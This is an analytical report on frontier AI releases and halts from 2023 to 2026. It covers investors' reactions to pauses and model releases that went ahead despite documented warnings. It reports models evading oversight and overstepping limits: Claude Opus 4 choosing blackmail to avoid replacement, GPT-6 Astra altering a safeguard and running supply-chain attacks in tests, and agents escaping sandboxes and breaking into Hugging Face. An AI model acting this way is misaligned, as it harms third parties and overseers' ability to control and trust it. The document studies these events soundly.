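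Aviation terminology also makes stopping less visible. *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) lists Boeing's "service bulletins" and the FAA's "directives" among the many terms in use. Consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, whose grandniece died in the second crash, explicitly called for a recall.

### Alphabet's fall in 2024

On 22 February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, after users shared historically absurd results such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, rose slightly that day but fell about 4.4% the following Monday, a loss of roughly $80 billion in market value. This was the first well-known share-price reaction to an AI company's halt, and it had little to do with danger.

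The market fell only about 0.4% that Monday, so if Alphabet's β was close to 1, its abnormal return was about −4%. That is unusually large for Alphabet, but investors had known about the pause since Thursday, and over the weekend they had read a lot of criticism of the company's culture and its ability to compete in AI. The fall therefore probably reflected doubts about Google's competence more than the cost of switching off one feature. The shares recovered within about three weeks, helped by a report that Apple was discussing using Gemini in the iPhone.

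### Anthropic's rise in 2026

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 to close at $106.45 on 30 November 2026, the day it announced that it had delayed training its next Claude model, according to WPXI. That was a gain of 15.9% from the previous close.

The next step in an event study is to calculate the expected return, but Anthropic's trading history was too short for this. The company had listed on 19 November, and because of a weekend and Thanksgiving, its shares had traded on only six earlier days. That gives five close-to-close daily returns, too few to estimate α and β reliably, particularly when they come from the frantic first days of a record share sale.

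Researchers who study new listings often assume instead that the share price moves exactly with the market, or they compare it with those of similar companies. Suppose the market had risen 2% on the day (an invented figure). Anthropic's abnormal return would be 13.9% with a β of 1 and still 9.9% with a β of 3. AI shares had been volatile, and a sell-off had already pushed the S&P 500 into a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak, according to a Scripps News headline. Even so, the market alone is unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 16%.

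It is harder to tell whether the rise was unusual for this share. Scripps News also reported that Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. That fall averages about 7% a day over six trading days. If moves of 7% were normal, the 15.9% rise was a little more than twice the usual size, which is notable but not extraordinary.

The announcement also contained less news than the headlines suggested. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the AI companies, points out that Anthropic's 26 October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new model. Anyone who bought the shares on or after 19 November could have known this. If the price already reflected the delay, only new details, such as the January start date and the possibility of an extension, could move it.

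Tech Trenches concluded that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". The earlier disclosure weakens that conclusion, because investors may have already accounted for the cost when they first priced the shares. It also weakens the opposite claim, that investors rewarded Anthropic for its caution.

Several other pieces of news could have moved the shares on the same day.

| News | When investors learned of it | Likely effect on the shares |
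|---|---|---|
| Details of the training delay | 30 November, before trading opened | Probably a small fall, or a rise if investors valued the caution |
| Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing and limits on training | The same essay | A rise if the rules would hold back rivals, a fall if they would slow Anthropic more |
| OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence | 30 November | A rise if investors thought rivals would slow down too |
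| Rumours that Anthropic had used AI to defeat encryption | The weekend before | A rise if they suggested a powerful model, a fall if they suggested danger |
| The shares' addition to MSCI's global indexes | Effective at the close on 30 November | A rise, because index funds had to buy |

The encryption rumours were unconfirmed, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on release of its next AI model*, reported that some experts thought them overblown. Anthropic's addition to the MSCI indexes, which Tech Trenches also reported, is easier to interpret. Funds that copy an index have to buy a share when it joins, and most buy near the end of the day. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon calculated that joining the S&P 500 raised a share's price by an average of more than 7% in the 1990s, but less than 1% in the 2010s. The effect could be larger for Anthropic because few of its shares were available.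 The $81 billion it sold to the public was about 5% of a company that investors expected to be worth $1.5 trillion, and existing holders usually can't sell for some months after a listing. But index companies announce additions in advance, so some traders had probably bought already.

Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, after Amodei had published his essay. They must then have risen about another 8% by the close, when index funds were buying and investors had already had the essay for hours. The opening rise is therefore a better measure of the reaction to the essay, although it also includes the reaction to the rumours and anything else that happened over the weekend.

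### What one day can show

The earlier valuation example put the direct cost of a six-week delay at about 1.1% of a company's value. If the halt lowered Anthropic's shares by that much, everything else that day must have raised them by about 17%. That is possible, given the index funds and the sharp fall in the days before. But no one could detect a 1.1% effect from one halt in a share that moves 7% a day. Researchers would need to average about 160 similar halts to detect it, or about 14 if the shares moved 2% a day.

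A very large penalty is easier to rule out. If the announcement had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, other news would have had to raise it by about 29% for the shares to close where they did. The day's trading is therefore reasonable evidence that a listed AI developer can announce a short, well-explained delay without its share price collapsing. It doesn't show how investors would react to a long halt, a halt after an accident, or one they had no warning of.

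According to WPXI, Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. By then the shares would have about two months of trading history, and the MSCI purchases would be over. If the company extended the delay and investors had not expected it, the abnormal return that day would be much better evidence of how they value a halt.

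## Which AI models were released despite documented warning signs?

Anthropic delayed a model in late 2026 without any visible penalty from investors. In other cases, developers have released a model after someone documented a problem with it. That isn't always reckless, because the developer may have fixed the problem or restricted the product so that the problem matters less. But a developer may also ignore the warning or accept the remaining risk. Developers responded in all of these ways across five releases between 2023 and 2026.

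### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to people from a waiting list. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft had tested earlier chatbots in India since late 2020 under the code name Sydney. In November 2022 a user complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney had become rude and had told them that reporting it was useless.

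The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training. Microsoft had also tried an early version of the model on some Bing users in India before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. Microsoft denied this when the *New York Times* asked in 2024, then confirmed it after the article appeared.

Within days of the launch, users published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that long conversations made the model more erratic, and on 17 February it limited conversations to five questions each. It began to relax the limit four days later.

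Microsoft said it could improve such a product only by letting people use it. This is partly true, since no laboratory can reproduce everything that millions of people will type. But the trials in India had already shown the behaviour, and Microsoft could easily have limited the length of conversations from the start. The executives who approved the launch may never have seen a complaint on a support forum, but they would almost certainly have known about a warning from OpenAI. If the *Journal*'s sources were right, Microsoft heard that warning and went ahead without the extra training.

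### GPT-4o, May 2024

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the warning sign was that its staff had had very little time to test for dangers. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that the safety team had to fit its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

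In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* added that staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check results suggesting that GPT-4o was safe enough to release. According to the *Journal*, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and lead them into dangerous or illegal acts. OpenAI's report, published in August, rated persuasion as "medium", the highest level at which its rules then allowed a release. Outsiders don't have the data to determine which account is right.

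Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, also examined GPT-4o. *Scheming research*, a list of its findings, describes the model as unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). OpenAI published that result in August, almost three months after the launch.

The catastrophe that the tests were meant to detect did not happen. GPT-4o's best-known fault appeared a year later, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users. But this doesn't show that a week of testing was enough, because a hurried test can pass a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one. OpenAI could not have known in May whether GPT-4o was dangerous.

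### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic asked Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 before its release. Apollo reported that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests, the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-copying malware. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, the report a developer issues with a new model.

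Anthropic said that a training fault, since fixed, had made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions. It trained the model further and released a later version on 22 May 2025. Anthropic therefore followed Apollo's advice, which applied only to the early version. But Apollo's list of evaluations includes no test of the released version, so the evidence that the fix worked comes from Anthropic.

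Further training did not, however, remove the blackmail behaviour. In the system card, Anthropic described an earlier version of its contrived office test, in which emails revealed that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values.

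Anthropic said it released Opus 4 anyway because it had found no consistent hidden aims, and because the model generally tended to behave safely and was not good at pursuing harmful aims by itself. Extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke in the final version, though more common than in earlier models. The company judged the remaining risk acceptable and disclosed it publicly. A month later, in its research on agentic misalignment, Anthropic reported that most of the 16 leading models it had tested, from several developers, would also resort to blackmail in a similar scenario. Withholding Opus 4 alone would therefore have removed only part of the danger.

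Anthropic also released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, in response to a third warning. In internal tests, the model had been better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the relevant threshold. The company added filters to block such advice and tightened the protection of the model's weights, but neither measure would stop a model from blackmailing someone.

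No real case of blackmail by Opus 4 is publicly known. Its release is probably the best-documented example of a developer responding to some warnings with a fix and to another with safeguards, then accepting the remaining risks.

### Grok 4, July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), launched Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. Everyone could see the warning, and it wasn't the first. In May, Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions and promised stricter reviews of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring.

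xAI deleted the July posts, restricted Grok's replies on X and went ahead with the launch. On 12 July it apologised and explained that an update had been live for 16 hours. The update included instructions that led Grok to echo the views of the X users it was replying to, even extremist ones. The company said that the fault was separate from the underlying language model and that it had removed the code responsible.

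If that is right, the posts were a warning more about how xAI ran its product than about Grok 4 itself. That should still have worried the company, because the same people were about to write Grok 4's instructions. Within days, users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects, and xAI changed the model's instructions again on 15 July.

xAI published no safety report with the launch. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission, and the company released a short report in August. Without one, outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had tested Grok 4 for the July behaviour or for more serious dangers. Musk did not offer a safety argument at the launch event. He said he thought that AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

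### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

An outside company, Irregular, confirmed the jump in ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at long simulated attacks, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Astra's scores on evasion tests hardly improved.

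Before releasing Astra, OpenAI paused some of the work on it in August while strengthening its security, which caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get stricter refusals, and separate filters are supposed to catch some of what the model lets through.

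The public version of GPT-6 Astra blocks advanced work such as writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first, only a small group of testers could use those abilities, and more defenders were to get access later. OpenAI released the model itself widely, starting with selected organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic had been more restrictive in April, giving Mythos Preview only to chosen companies.

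OpenAI thus responded to the warning about hackers with a restriction, which protects the public only as long as its filters and refusals work.

### Is a better-behaved model a safe one?

Astra could also do harm without a malicious user, by attacking something on its own initiative during a task. Several comparisons in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggest it was less likely to do so than Sol.

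| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way around a warning or a refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in a simulated workplace, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board meant for other AI agents | 52% | 0% |
| Seriously misbehaved in a replay of OpenAI engineers' tasks | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,600 |

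The tests in the first three rows were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so rates should be much lower in ordinary use. In the replay of 54,218 tasks, Astra's serious lapses included altering a safeguard that kept unreviewed code from going live.

OpenAI wrote that it was confident about releasing Astra to the public because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It also concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet the company's framework.

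The comparison with Sol partly supports OpenAI's decision to release Astra, because many customers would otherwise have kept using Sol, which misbehaved more often. But the halting rule depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. In a made-up example, if a new model is half as likely to misbehave as the old one but can do three times as much damage when it does, the expected harm rises by half. Astra was much better at hacking than Sol, so its lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't by itself show that it was safer.

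OpenAI also acknowledged limits to its evidence, reporting that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when researchers asked it to. On 9 September, six days after the release, it revised the system card to state more clearly that a test with no failures does not show that a model will be reliable elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, makes a similar point about whether Astra would stay within the limits of its tasks.

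### What the UK's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested Astra before its release. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. The whole environment was simulated, with other AI models playing the computers and people that Astra dealt with.

In some runs Astra left the exercise and carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It invented identities, made harmless contributions to a project to earn its developers' trust, and submitted the malicious code. OpenAI's system card reported this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to forbid internet access more explicitly, it occurred in two of 500 runs.

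A rate of two in 500 is low but matters for a widely used product. If customers gave Astra a hypothetical 100,000 tasks as likely to prompt an attack as this one, that rate would produce about 400 attacks. Few customers set tasks like that, and OpenAI's filters would probably stop many of the attacks. But some customers write vaguer instructions than a testing institute does.

AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. The 12% and 29.2% figures probably come from different versions of the test, so the higher one doesn't mean the model had become worse.

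OpenAI may not have known the higher figure in early September, but it knew about the behaviour, because the system card included AISI's first results on release day. Those results were easy to miss, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a much shorter summary published at the same time, did not mention them and described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

AISI's results conflict with that description. Part of the difference may come from skill, since AISI counted completed attacks and a weaker model's failed attempts would not be included. OpenAI's training may also have worked for the kinds of temptation the company had tested but not for an unfamiliar one. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply then told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when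 its written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

The results have two major limits. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks in the public product. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently with real targets.

A model that attacks only what it takes to be a simulation is still dangerous if it can be mistaken. In earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. AISI had such a problem in its own tests, when agents acted against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. AISI concluded that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

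### Did testers say they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe?

Rodriguez makes the stronger accusation that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

Her claim is closest to what Apollo reported. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, with full access for only two. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", citing the short testing period and the model's frequent awareness of being tested.

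Apollo was describing how little its own tests could show, which is not quite a verdict on the whole product. For example, it did not assess the filters against hackers. It had been more definite about earlier OpenAI models. It had reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison.

The other testers reached narrower conclusions. AISI found a specific bad behaviour but was unsure whether it would occur in reality. It did not have time to finish testing how well people could monitor Astra, and made no overall claim about this. Gray Swan, a security company, found that hostile instructions hidden in emails or web pages succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for Sol. Irregular measured how dangerous the model's skills were, but not how it would use them.

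One tester said its results revealed little about Astra's alignment, and another found unauthorised attacks in a simulation. No tester is on record as advising against the release, whereas Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI itself published the testers' doubts.

Even so, OpenAI treated two kinds of uncertainty differently. In August it paused work because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but in September it released the model even though Apollo could not say whether it was aligned. The monitoring OpenAI added to the public product can stop suspicious activity, and the company would probably argue, correctly, that this covers some of the doubt about alignment. But OpenAI had also reported that Astra was harder to monitor, so this protection had become weaker just when the evidence that the model was aligned was in doubt.

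Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.6 after a similar problem in February 2026, when Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the model. In preliminary tests, the model had shown so much awareness of being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further work.

### What followed Astra's release

In late September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for Medicare statistics. Help Net Security's account does not name the model, so the break-in can't count as evidence against Astra. OpenAI also decided that month to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links that decision to the weaknesses AISI had found, while other press reports cite internal tests in which the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

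OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On 1 December AISI reported that both this model and the original GPT-6 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Sol did not succeed in any of its runs.

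TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* notes that AISI had expected to use the test for several months. A typical successful run cost $168 with the newer model and $429 with the older one.

These results support OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical but don't show that its restrictions failed. AISI had again switched off the safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a set-up error let the models reach internal systems without first having to break in. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. None of these reports traces a real attack to the public version of Astra.

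### Did anyone give a commercial reason?

| Release | Commercial reason on record | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot | Taking search advertising from Google | Microsoft executives |
| GPT-4o | Launching before Google's developer conference | Unnamed people quoted by the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Claude Opus 4 | None known | |
| Grok 4 | None known | |
| GPT-6 Astra | None known | |

At the Bing launch, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said that a race was starting that day, and another executive told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. The *New York Times* later reported an internal email from March 2023 in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product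 tends to win in the long run. Schillace wrote this a month after the Bing launch, so the email shows how at least one executive thought about speed, but not why Microsoft released the chatbot.

The evidence on GPT-4o is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources and an allegation in a lawsuit. The sources told the *Journal* that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference, which began the day after the release. The lawsuit, brought by a family over their son's death, alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing short to beat Google.

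Musk announced in late June, before the antisemitic posts appeared, that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, so the timing of the release proves little about xAI's motives. xAI can still be criticised for keeping to that date after the posts. Neither Musk at the launch nor xAI in its apology gave rivals or revenue as the reason for doing so.

Rodriguez's argument about Astra is based on competition across the industry, and she cites no message, witness or document connecting that competition to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI maintained that Astra met the normal standard, and did not say it had used the exception its framework allows when rivals are careless. The weeks of paused work are evidence that the company was willing to accept some delay.

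OpenAI has not publicly explained why it released the model instead of giving AISI a little more time to finish its tests. Competition is one possible reason. Another is that OpenAI expected little benefit from a longer delay, because a model that often recognises a test would probably still recognise it a month later.

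## When AI developers have halted, what made them do it?

At least eleven halts of AI models became public between April 2025 and November 2026. Developers chose ten of them, and the US government ordered the other.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Complaints that it flattered users | The new version | ChatGPT, on the previous version |
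| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Wish for more safety tests | Publication of the weights | All of OpenAI's products |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking skill seen in tests | General release | Use by chosen companies |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Officials' fear that users could evade the safeguards | Access to both models | Sale of older Claude models |
| OpenAI's research runs, July 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | Runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Sales to customers |
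| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | The break-in and Astra's hacking skill | RL on the latest models, the largest planned run, some work on Astra | Smaller training runs and sales |
| Anthropic's training, summer 2026 | Claude's break-ins at three organisations | Riskier RL and outside hacking tests | Sales to customers |
| Meta's Muse, by September 2026 | Safety and security concerns | A launch | Release of another Muse model |
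| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Sales to customers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal test results | The planned October release | Sale of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's next Claude model, November 2026 | None, by Anthropic's account | Pretraining | Sale of existing models |

### Four halts before the summer of 2026

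OpenAI could have avoided the first halt by listening to its own testers. Before it updated GPT-4o in late April 2025, some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence against the update, and it went ahead. Within days, users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas.

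OpenAI began rolling back its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025, and the process took about a day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI gave up little by halting, because it went back to the version it had been running the week before.

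In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and pointed out that no one can take back weights after publication. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. It also published a study in which its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, the model did not reach the High level in OpenAI's safety framework.

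That study is good evidence that OpenAI used at least some of the time for safety work, but OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. On the day Altman announced the delay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, which gave OpenAI a reason to improve its own model before releasing it.

Anthropic gave up more when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, although no accident had happened. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. An unauthorised group still gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

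Limited computing power may have made a small release convenient for Anthropic, which has had trouble serving all its customers. But two days after Anthropic's announcement, its main rival, OpenAI, was finishing a cybersecurity product that it also planned to give only to a small set of partners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The White House ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which lasted about 18 days. OpenAI carried on selling, and on 22 June, with Anthropic still "in limbo with the U.S. government", it released a more capable and more permissive version of its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). That release was narrower than Fable 5's, but it shows how an order against one company leaves its competitors free to gain customers.

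### The Hugging Face break-in

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. A week later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. KTVU reported that the models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. The models had been taking a hacking test in a supposedly isolated environment.

After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Altman said in late September that this was still the most severe event OpenAI had seen.

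OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token it produces, then passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

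In August, OpenAI stopped some work on Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, because of the model's test results. It also paused RL for two weeks, citing both the break-in and those results. It resumed its largest planned run on 28 August and gave no figure for what the delays had cost.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found Claude's break-ins. It then stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have found the break-ins much later, which would have delayed the pause.

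Other companies kept releasing models. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test, and five days later it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI was slowing down. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had an interest in showing that companies could act responsibly alone.

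### OpenAI's eleven days in September

On 25 September, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents that took place on US government websites over the summer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI's agents had found developer keys at the Department of Education and copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission to another website. The agencies said no non-public information had been exposed. Many readers would have assumed from the timing that these incidents caused the pause.

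OpenAI paused training because of a different incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI later said that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause started on 20 September, five days before the company told the public.

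OpenAI also took 22 days to announce that the pause was over. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, training restarted six days later, and OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. During those 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought that the pause might still be in force.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI said it fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route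 to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

This is useful evidence, since OpenAI had tried to break its own defences and had published embarrassing results. But "trivially" leaves room for difficult routes, which a more capable model may find easy. The tests also concerned the barriers around the models, so they don't show that OpenAI had made the models any less likely to look for a way through. OpenAI did its own checking and was alone in judging that the fixes were good enough.

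OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause, so customers waited until November for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, and at first gave only some users access.

OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. If it does, short interruptions could become a normal part of training, which would make them easier to plan for and announce.

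### Anthropic's delay

Incidents prompted OpenAI's pauses, but Anthropic says none prompted its delay in pretraining. Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection for the model's weights before it began.

Anthropic reports a lot of work on both. It has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. The number of fixes shows that much needed repair, but it is weak evidence of how hard the weights now are to steal, because one remaining flaw could be enough.

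Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The staff came mainly from the teams that train and run its models. These moves may set Anthropic back more than the six-week pause, since the first group moved indefinitely and the training teams will be smaller when pretraining starts.

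Customers noticed the delay less because it left every current model on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic also held back general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, from Scripps News, reports that Amodei said these launch setbacks had caused "costly delays". Even so, the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its stock-market debut.

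Criticism from people worried about AI safety may have influenced Anthropic too. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. The protests may help explain why Amodei wrote about the delay at length on 30 November, but they can't have caused it, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its prospectus on 26 October.

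In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley offers an explanation based on competition. He argues that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made distillation harder. Anthropic would then have lost less of its lead by delaying than it would have a year earlier.

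Dearnaley also explains why such a company might slow down without stopping. Suppose it believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if it stays in the lead, but only a 60% chance if a rival leads. By its own estimate, giving up the lead would double the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 40%, while a delay that kept it in the lead would not add this risk. These numbers are his illustration, and a company's interests could distort its belief that it is the safest developer.

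### Why they stopped where they did

Of the ten voluntary halts, five followed something a model had already done, four were based on test results or general caution, and Meta's explanation for the other is too vague to classify. At least six of the ten came after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-ins that summer may have made staff and directors more willing to accept a delay, even at companies that named no incident as the trigger.

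The halts that followed break-ins were comparatively easy to justify under the halting rule. A break-in removes most of the doubt about whether a model can carry one out. The danger came from the company's own models running on its own machines, so stopping them removed most of the danger, whatever rivals did. The developer also bore part of the loss, through lawsuits and investigations.

The cost was also fairly low because customers could keep using the existing models. If Anthropic withdrew every model for two weeks, it would lose about $2.6 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate, before any savings on computing. In the earlier hypothetical example, a six-week training pause cost $1 billion if the company moved its machines to other work. Two weeks at that rate would cost about $0.3 billion, so withdrawing the models would cost nearly eight times as much.

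That may be why no developer in the table voluntarily withdrew a model from sale without an immediate replacement. OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o update with the previous version, and the government imposed the Fable 5 suspension. The other halts delayed products that hadn't reached customers or stopped work that customers couldn't see.

Most of the halts were also short. Among those with a known length, the shortest lasted days and most lasted between 11 days and about six weeks. The main exception is Mythos, which Anthropic held back for about four months, even though another developer could build a model with similar hacking skills. If the argument about rivals were right, Anthropic would have been less willing to hold back Mythos than to pause a model that had escaped its sandbox. It held Mythos back for longer, which is some of the best evidence that a developer will accept a substantial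 commercial cost before anything has gone wrong.

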